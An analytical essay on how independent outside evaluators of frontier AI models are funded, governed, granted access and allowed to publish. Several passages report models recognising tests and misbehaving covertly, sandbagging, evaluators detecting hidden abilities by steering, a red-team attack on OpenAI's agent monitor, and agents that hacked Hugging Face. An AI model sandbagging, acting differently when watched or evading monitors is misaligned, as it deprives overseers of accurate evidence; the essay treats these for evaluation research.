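Back-checks would suit some AI evaluations much better than others. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 95% of a set of dangerous requests, a second team with the same access could rerun a sample. When METR judges that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models is low, there is no comparable test to rerun. A second team could reread the evidence and disagree, but no measurement would settle which team was right.

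The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's plants had legal limits to meet and a regulator that could punish them. A frontier developer has no general legal duty to admit outside evaluators, so it could respond to a stricter arrangement by inviting none. METR also published unwelcome findings on Anthropic's research, which an evaluator trying only to please its host would not have done, so it would be unfair to assume that AI evaluators are as compromised as Gujarat's auditors were.

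### Ways of paying evaluators

No method of payment removes every tie, because the developer of an unreleased model can usually still refuse entry.

| Source of support | Who chooses the evaluator | What a harsh report could cost the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The developer | The next contract |
| Donations | The evaluator chooses its projects, but needs consent to test private models | Future access, and possibly the goodwill of donors who own shares in the developer |
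| Computing credits from the developer | Usually the developer | The credits and future access |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Future access, if developers can reject the fund's choice |
| Government budget | The government | Future access where the law does not guarantee it, and political support |

Direct payment by the developer is the simplest method, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows it as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. A flat fee would meet that condition, but the developer also decides whether to hire the evaluator again, so the evaluator can still lose money by reporting bad news. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on outside firms that the developers select. This is close to the truth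 for unreleased models, but METR has tested models that anyone can download without being invited to do so. The Federation wants a clearinghouse to fund and accredit evaluators.

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need to charge the developer a fee. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations. METR refuses payment from AI companies and, it says, from their employees, which is a stricter rule than the letter's. But Koivula and Tlaie think philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the amount of testing that governments and the public now want. The developer also still chooses the evaluator, even when the evaluator declines a fee. The reformers in Gujarat no longer let plants pay or choose their auditors.

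Because token limits affect scores, an evaluator that relies on a developer's free computing credits depends on that developer for the strength of its test. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it tokens. An evaluator could buy its own tokens for a public model if donors gave it enough money, but it would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

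Adan and colleagues treat this difference as central. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and recorded who designed each test and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access behind it. Teams that designed the tests without controlling those resources had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from how the researchers scored the projects. They counted a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. One of their criteria for independence was whether evaluators could test aggressively without risking access. They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers. That is fair for money already promised, but an evaluator that needs the grant renewed next year still has a reason to keep the donor satisfied.

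Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, financed mainly by the leading AI companies, that would select and pay evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, close to the average audit fee for an S&P 500 company. A non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators working with a single developer would rotate after a set period.

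This is the closest of the proposals to the Gujarat arrangement, because it takes both payment and selection away from the company under test. It would still need safeguards against its contributors acting together, since competing developers might all prefer evaluators who ask for little access and finish quickly. Rotation also has a drawback when there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world, because each new team has to learn the developer's systems before it can criticise them.

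Koivula and Tlaie find the German inspection bodies known as TÜV encouraging. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association shows that an industry can pay for honest inspection of itself. But an association that insures a boiler loses money if its inspector misses a crack. An AI fund would have no such stake in accuracy unless it also had to pay for the harm that evaluators failed to foresee. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers and liability law to play a part eventually, but they accept that AI risks are harder to insure because those risks could affect everyone at once.

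Governments can fund evaluators without asking developers for anything, and officials have less reason than a contractor to fear losing a customer. They may have other reasons to be lenient with a developer, for instance if it is a national champion or an important supplier. State funding does not always give an institute control of its work. When Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined a 2025 international test of AI agents led by Britain and Singapore, its researchers built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself, but they note that this does not settle whether it could have repeated the evaluation alone.

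### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

The AEF-1 standard, which the AI Evaluator Forum first published in 2025, is the main attempt to turn all this into rules. Its authors include Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi, who now work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio respectively, so evaluators wrote the standard by which they are supposed to be judged. That is a good reason to read the clauses closely, although financial auditors and doctors have also written rules for their own professions.

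Much of AEF-1 concerns the conditions of the work, such as access, computing power, time and the freedom to choose methods and present results. Two clauses deal directly with evaluators' ties to companies. Section 2.2 requires that the company supplying the system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose clearly any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist for these disclosures includes questions about equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and about whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

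An evaluator under the developer's control fails section 2.2 whatever it discloses, but one with a conflict of interest can satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing it. Disclosure suits a small field because it doesn't exclude the few people who know enough to do the work. Readers must then decide how much to discount the findings. To do that, they need to know roughly how much a conflict affects findings, and no experiment like the one in Gujarat has measured this for AI evaluators.

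A developer can also control an evaluator without holding shares in it or seats on its board. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer's excessive control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence, even when the developer imposes it for security.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the evaluators in two posts in late 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, Guidelight's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of these charities. A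 METR board member who was once METR's chief operating officer had also been a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman notes a few exceptions to the pattern, including the Center for Democracy & Technology. He says that he used AI extensively to map the connections and asks readers to report mistakes, so the map is more useful for deciding what to investigate than as a finished audit.

He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded their inspectors. Most people would want to know more before trusting those inspectors. But the comparison leaves out that many donors to AI safety are motivated by fear of what AI might do. A donor who owns shares in a developer gains from reassuring reports, but may be paying for evaluations because they sincerely believe the technology could be catastrophic. It is hard to say whether such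 a donor's funding would make an evaluator more lenient or more critical.

Shared donors cause a second problem even when nobody favours a developer. Donors tend to fund people who see the world as they do, and evaluators with the same outlook may overlook the same things, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Longino's argument for exposing background assumptions to outsiders applies to evaluators as well as developers.

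Bak-Coleman supports his case with METR's own test for conflicts. Under METR's policy, staff imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR wrote the test for conflicts among the staff working on a particular risk assessment, and Bak-Coleman extends it to the finances of a whole field. It is fair to ask that broader question, since an outside evaluation is meant to earn strangers' trust. But METR has not broken its policy merely because some of its donors own shares.

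After the post appeared, people involved in AEF-1 contacted Bak-Coleman and referred him to the standard. He responded with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), in which he complains that the standard's 19 pages ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest and goes through what he considers its loopholes.

His best-supported objection concerns time. The question about employment covers people who "simultaneously" work for a developer, so an evaluator who left last month, or who has a job offer from the company, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of the gap:

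- One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion, and whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- METR credited a recent OpenAI employee in a report that evaluated OpenAI, but did not mention the earlier job in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

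The wording of the question supports him. But section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which plainly covers a pending job offer. Bak-Coleman's evidence in the Anthropic case comes from the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the job talks even though the employment question did not require it. A careless evaluator could still answer every question and leave out something important. Asking about the past four years and any current job talks would fix most of this with almost no extra effort. Disclosure does not resolve the harder question of whether someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic should be assessing Anthropic at all.

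His objection about competitors is narrower. Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under test but does not mention control by its rivals, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that tests Anthropic, and that evaluator would have a reason to be too harsh. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which is embedded at OpenAI as an evaluator and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. In its letter of September 2026, the Forum goes further than the standard and says that frontier AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators, though a minority investment like Anthropic's might still be allowed.

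Under American heart specialists' rules for writing medical guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. To keep scarce expertise, an AI evaluator could similarly let a specialist with a conflict of interest run technical tests while colleagues without the conflict decide what the results mean.

Bak-Coleman also invents a character who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, then leaves to start an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While testing his sister's company, the character accepts a job offer from her. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The example is deliberately absurd, but each conflict in it is ordinary, and METR's disclosure about close personal relationships shows that evaluators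 already recognise one of them. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators could answer much of this objection by naming their large donors and asking them to declare any significant holdings.

He expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than individual intentions, and that the public must be able to see evaluators as independent. This dismisses the sales too quickly, because someone who has sold all their shares in a developer no longer gains when the share price rises. Readers should give some credit for that. If only appearances counted, an evaluator could never improve its standing by actually removing a conflict of interest.

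Evaluators have the least adequate answer to the objection that they depend on developers for future access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address a developer's power to shape a current evaluation by controlling who gets the next one. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research that raises the same concern about academics who depend on industry resources. Even when nobody censors them, these academics face pressure to avoid findings that might end their access. Evaluators have been candid about the problem. METR, for example, has described its incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. But nearly every evaluator of unreleased models could make the same disclosure, so it does not help readers choose among them. To remove the incentive, someone other than the developer would have to decide who gets future access.

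## Access to models, records and staff

Whoever decides which evaluators get access also decides what that access includes. A developer can be generous in one respect and strict in another, for example by providing a version of the model without safeguards but allowing only a week to test it. Readers therefore learn little from a report that mentions "deep access" unless it lists what the evaluator received.

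### What access consists of

The simplest form is black-box access, in which evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. They may also see the raw reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Grey-box access is anything in between.

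The version of the model that evaluators receive also matters. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it. An evaluator who tests only this version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or is refusing to use it. A developer can help by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. It can also supply checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, so that evaluators can see when an ability or unwanted behavior appeared.

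Documents and logs show what evaluators cannot learn from the model itself, such as what went into the training data, how the developer ran its own tests and which incidents it knows about. Staff can fill gaps in these records. An engineer may remember an abandoned test or a result that nobody could explain. Engineers are likely to be less frank with a manager in the room, which is a good reason for the private conversations requested in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

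Time and computing power limit how much use evaluators can make of their other access. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 responses. An evaluator who collects 1,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and needs about 30,000 responses to raise that chance to 95%. If the developer allows 2,000 responses a day, collecting 30,000 takes 15 days. A cap on queries can therefore lower *d*, the chance of finding a fault, even for an evaluator with a helpful-only model and no filters.

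### Access Levels and the EU Code of Practice

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grouped most of these items into model access, information and time. They defined three Access Levels, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, raw reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Topics covered in and excluded from training, the model's standing instructions, the developer's assertions about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
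| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model selects its words, the probabilities it assigns to them, the filters' responses | Settings for tools and data access, a detailed account of how the developer tested the model | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, custom forms of training, direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

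They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation, or one the developer can open to evaluators without exposing secrets.

The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code commits its signatories to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but does not define "appropriate" access in detail. It recognises three standards of practice, and Charnock and colleagues match "best practice" to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" methods to AL3.

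Charnock and colleagues argue for AL1 partly by analogy with the Code, which requires signatories to give evaluators who monitor a released model the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning. They think evaluators should get the same before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. For AL2 they cite precedents. OpenAI has let outsiders train its models on their own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters to attack. They found no case of an outside evaluator testing a closed model with white-box access, so they treat AL3 as going beyond the state of the art.

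This is a reasonable reading, but Charnock and colleagues accept that others could read the Code differently, and that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with it. The precedents for AL2 come from different companies and years, so they don't establish that any evaluator has received everything in AL2 at once. AL1 is more demanding than the word "minimal" suggests. Its definition gives evaluators at least 20 business days, while Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to design new tests or repeat old ones.

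The labels are not yet stable either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but puts raw reasoning in AL2. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a separate scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" from AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" should therefore say whether that included the model's reasoning.

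None of the three Access Levels includes conversations with staff, so an evaluator could receive everything in AL3 without ever speaking privately to the people who trained the model. Computing power has no heading of its own, although the Code mentions computing budgets and engineering support.

### The case for going beyond black-box testing

The argument that evaluators need more than queries is older than the levels. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues objected that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the paper, evaluators may also misidentify why a model gave an answer, because they don't know how its developer built it. Casper and colleagues wanted white-box access, as well as "outside-the-box"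 access to information such as training methods and documentation.

Developers have since moved somewhat in this direction. Evaluators now sometimes see raw reasoning, and the Code lists activations among the things a signatory might provide. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper on Access Levels, so that paper's support for deeper access is not fully independent of the 2024 argument.

The newest reason for deeper access is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3 that would have been impossible with ordinary black-box access. Researchers edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.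 Editing a model's reasoning could disturb its behaviour in other ways, but because removal and insertion had opposite effects, it is more likely that the content of the passages mattered.

Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found signs of unspoken awareness in the model's activations at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. In another Anthropic analysis, a tool that translates activations into text found such signs 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test.

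Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from better access, but these figures come largely from developers' own research. They are a good reason to distrust reasoning that merely looks innocent. They don't fully support Apollo's advice to assume that awareness of testing always affects black-box results, because they cover only a few models and the size of the effect may vary widely between tests.

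### Looking for a hidden ability at each level

If a model solves 10% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, an evaluator will want to know whether it could do better. The model may lack the skill, or it may be refusing, struggling with poor tools, or deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that if a model successfully hides a dangerous ability, its developer may release it without adequate safeguards, monitoring or restrictions on who can use it.

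An evaluator without access before release can test only the public product. The product's filters and refusals may lower the score, and query limits may leave too few results to analyse. The evaluator then can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that the test failed to reveal it. If the evaluator does find a hidden ability, the public already has access to the model.

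At AL1, the evaluator can switch off the filters and test the helpful-only version. If the score jumps to 60%, the ability exists and refusal training was hiding it. The evaluator can also compare checkpoints. A score that falls sharply late in training while related skills improve would be suspicious. The evaluator can also read the model's raw reasoning, which might contain a plan to fail. If the score stays at 10% and the reasoning looks like a sincere effort, the evaluator can report that prompting did not bring out a greater ability. The model could still be sandbagging if it keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning.

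AL2 lets the evaluator train the model further. If the model's score rises sharply after brief training on a few correct solutions, it probably had the skill already, because so few examples should not be enough to teach advanced hacking. If the score doesn't change after training, the evaluator may have used the wrong examples or too few of them. To check that the examples did not teach the skill, the evaluator could give the same training to a comparable model that lacks it. Access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word also helps, because the evaluator can measure how close the model came to a correct answer without collecting hundreds of attempts.

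At AL3, the evaluator can look for activations associated with recognising a test, suppress them and run the tasks again. If the score then rose from 10% to 40% while scores on harmless tasks stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the model had held back because it recognised the test. Anthropic has used this technique, known as steering, to study misbehaviour in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. The evaluator might also find an innocent explanation for the low score in the training records, such as a decision to remove hacking material from the data.

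If steering changes nothing, the evaluator can be more confident, but not certain, that the model lacks the ability. The search may have missed the relevant activations, or the model may have underperformed for a reason unrelated to being tested. A careful report would list the methods that failed to find a hidden ability and describe how well they find one that researchers have planted in another model.

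### Security risks and ways to reduce them

Hurel and colleagues used three workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven categories of risk that a developer takes when it opens up a model in this way. Google supported the project, but the participants also included evaluators, two of whom co-wrote AEF-1.

- Model theft means taking the weights or copying a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers.
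- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation means altering the model itself, for example by planting a hidden behaviour that later affects other users.
- A safety bypass tricks an unaltered model into ignoring its safeguards.
- Accidental exposure happens when someone leaks sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise happens when an attacker steals an evaluator's login details.
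- Access persistence means that an evaluator's account keeps working after the project ends and someone exploits it.

Any of these could also help someone use a model to cause harm. For example, a dishonest evaluator might use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

The team's Access–Risk Matrix gives an indicative severity rating to each combination of these categories and six types of access, which range from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure. This is more useful than a general warning about deep access because different types of access create different risks. An evaluator who can read weights might steal them, and one who can change weights might sabotage the model. Stolen login details are a danger in both cases.

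Even black-box access carries some risk. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have copied its models by querying them on a large scale. But DeepSeek would have needed only the access that OpenAI already sold to customers. Developers weighing the risk of admitting an evaluator should count only what the evaluator could do that a customer could not. That difference may be very small for ordinary queries, but it is considerable for access to a model without safeguards and larger still for access to weights.

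In 2023, Meta's LLaMA model leaked after the company distributed it to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are still hypothetical, and most of their other examples did not involve evaluators. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. Companies rarely disclose such incidents, so it is impossible to tell from the public record how common they are.

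Researchers received copies of LLaMA, but evaluators can often work without a copy of the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations on them through a controlled interface, or it can invite evaluators to work on its premises. Evaluators could train or inspect the model under either arrangement. An interface can still leak information about the model. Researchers have recovered details of a commercial model's architecture from the probabilities it returned.

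For each category of risk in the matrix, Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual mitigations, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles behind them are familiar from computer security. Evaluators should get only the access their task requires, for only as long as they need it, and everyone should plan on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get in. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms for sensitive documents, confidentiality agreements and records of who opened which file. These measures take up the time of staff who may have little experience with them, but common standards could reduce the time needed.

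Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them, and the test would then measure memory instead of ability. The Code therefore forbids signatories from undermining an evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. A developer can still keep security records by logging which account ran which operation, without storing the questions or answers.

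New technology may eventually protect both evaluators and developers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google DeepMind was trying out cryptographically secure environments for tests that use private benchmarks. In principle, such an environment can run an evaluator's questions on a developer's model without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient before developers can depend on them for very large computations. The tools also would not help an evaluator who needs to interview an engineer.

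*AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, published in March 2024 by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, warned that evaluators who examine an AI system's data may see sensitive information about people who have no say in the arrangement. A confidentiality agreement between the developer and the evaluator protects these people only indirectly, so it is safer to remove their details first wherever the evaluation doesn't need them.

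### What developers said they granted

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a comparison of eight developers based on their survey answers and public documents. It recorded nothing about external testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The other five described arrangements that differed considerably from one another.

| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Least restricted version | Limits on queries |
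|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Pre-release snapshots | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Helpful-only or base model | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Model with filters off | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | Higher than for customers, but capped |
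| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model | None |

None of the five developers reported giving evaluators a model's weights or activations. The least restricted versions in the table all fall within AL1, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with government institutes suggests that state evaluators sometimes get more access. Google, xAI and Z.ai said they did not log or keep evaluators' inputs and outputs. Anthropic used settings that prevented storage, and OpenAI offered this on request where technically feasible.

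The companies also differed on when the testing took place. OpenAI said outside testers finished their safety tests after it had deployed the model widely inside the company, while xAI and Z.ai said theirs finished before. Tests finished after internal deployment can still inform a public release, but they are too late to prevent harm from employees' use of the model or from agents running on the company's systems.

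xAI's answer is the hardest to assess. More than five weeks is at least 25 business days, yet Charnock and colleagues, writing two months later, found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20. They relied on public information, so they may have missed a private arrangement. But xAI did not name its evaluators, and nobody else can ask them how long they had or what they did. All the figures for length are also maximums, and a developer that gave one organisation five weeks may have given the others five days.

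The survey describes only the organisations that developers chose to admit. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that groups without a relationship with the companies often cannot get full access to models or training data. Some of the survey is also out of date, because Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access in October 2026 and OpenAI started its own pilots in November. Zvi Mowshowitz judges that OpenAI's pilots fall short of the employee-level access it had promised.

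Apollo proposes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff used in their safety tests, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. The rule is attractive because a developer would find it awkward to argue that a method it relies on is useless to others. However, a developer that never examines its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them, so the rule works best alongside a fixed minimum such as AL1.

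### Whether more access means better evidence

An evaluator may have free access to a developer's offices and still learn little about whether its model is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that outsiders' new access to AI companies produces useful results.

Access to a model's activations lets an evaluator find patterns in them, but learning what a pattern means takes further experiments. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. Her example is a biology paper claiming that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. A similar problem can arise in white-box testing. An evaluator may find activations that appear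 whenever a model faces a test, but they might reflect the formal wording of test questions rather than recognition of being tested. The evaluator could check this by rewriting the questions in casual language.

In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that even sound benchmarks can mislead because of how companies interpret and market the results. They urge policymakers to demand evidence for the particular claim a company is making. By that standard, 20 days of white-box work on a model's knowledge of biology would provide almost no evidence about whether the model deceives its users.

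Broader access can even make results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-wrote the paper, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, introduces more sources of variation. More access also allows more checks, and each check can raise a false alarm. An evaluator who runs 100 checks on a faultless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false alarms, because evaluators can repeat tests and understand their context better. That is plausible if evaluators have time to repeat the tests, but much less so if they receive thousands of files and have a week to read them.

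Evaluators also have to know what to look for. The Hugging Face investigators noticed the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts, but a less experienced team with the same permission might have analysed the incomplete data and reported that it had received full cooperation.

Still, extra time and skill cannot always make up for a lack of access. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Evaluators who can only query the model would struggle to find one even if they had all the training data. Access therefore sets an upper limit on *d*, and the quality of the work determines how close an evaluator gets to it. A well-designed black-box test is better evidence than a careless search through a model's activations, but only for faults that black-box testing could find.

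## Trade secrets, redaction and the right to publish

An evaluator who finds a fault can warn the public only if the terms of the evaluation allow it, and in the early years they often did not. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should regard its first work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit or meaningful oversight, partly because METR did all of that work under non-disclosure agreements.

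Evaluators now publish much more, but developers still ask them to leave out information the developers call "confidential". Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, can prevent harm, but it can also hide a fault, which lowers *p*, the chance that a known fault becomes public.

### What developers mean by confidential

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it, such as a training method. The best argument for withholding one is that publication can't be undone, and a rival could copy in a week what took the developer years to work out. If inviting evaluators meant losing such secrets, developers would stop inviting them. Evaluators can also expose secrets unintentionally. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of METR's keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems.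 METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably worry that a later attack would.

The argument is weaker when the secret is also the evidence for a safety claim. If a developer says its training did not teach a model to deceive, readers would mainly need to check a description of that training, which is also a trade secret. The developer may have good reason to keep the description private, but it can't then expect outsiders to accept the claim.

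Security details include weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing a working attack before OpenAI fixed the monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it. If a fix takes a long time, the evaluator can still report that a serious weakness exists and how long the developer has known about it.

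Dangerous technical information, such as the steps for making a pathogen more infectious, is the best candidate for permanent redaction. The harm would fall on people who have no part in the evaluation, and no software update could undo it. Evaluators have little reason to object, because readers can judge the danger without seeing the steps. If a model gave novices substantial help with a laboratory procedure, the evaluator can publish the number of trials and the experts' ratings but remove the model's answers. But developers can define this category too broadly. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's October assessment partly by arguing that the material could speed up other developers. If knowledge that speeds up AI research counts as dangerous, so does almost every trade secret about training.

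Customers never agreed to the evaluation, and the developer may have a legal duty to protect their data. Evaluators rarely need to publish names. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The investigators explained this without naming the customer, and readers can still follow the events. Because a total identifies nobody, privacy does not justify hiding how many customers an incident affected.

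Other facts are confidential only because publishing them would embarrass the developer, help someone sue it or lower its share price. Companies seldom defend this secrecy openly, but there is a serious argument for it. Employees who expect a hostile lawyer to read their admissions will write fewer of them down, which leaves evaluators with poorer records. A developer planning to sell shares might also put off inviting evaluators until after the sale.

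However, this argument gets stronger as the finding gets worse, so it would protect developers most when the public has most to lose. Prospective investors also need to know about serious faults. The law can encourage candour in other ways. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its final reports on air accidents, but nobody may use them as evidence in a civil action for damages.

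A single passage can belong to several of these categories. An internal estimate of how much AI has accelerated a company's research could help its rivals and alarm regulators. One test of the developer's reason for withholding such a figure is whether it would publish the same kind of figure if the result were flattering. For example, a company that advertises its high scores on a benchmark can't easily claim that a low score on the same benchmark is a trade secret.

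Another reason OpenAI said little about the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was that it had not finished investigating. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the company was still trying to understand what had happened, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report when its review was complete. Early accounts of a complicated incident are often wrong, so a short delay was reasonable. About a month later OpenAI published the 37-page report on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

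### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters reported that both companies privately sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

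Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

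The accusation rests on anonymous sources, and the companies' positions were changing within days, so the story is better evidence of what they asked for than of what they eventually got. But Anthropic confirmed on the record that it wanted to approve some reports. A newcomer may well misunderstand a model, and a right to comment would let Anthropic point out the mistake, but a right of approval would also let it block a correct finding. Anthropic would decide when the relationship was mature enough for the newcomer to publish freely, and a new firm has little power to argue.

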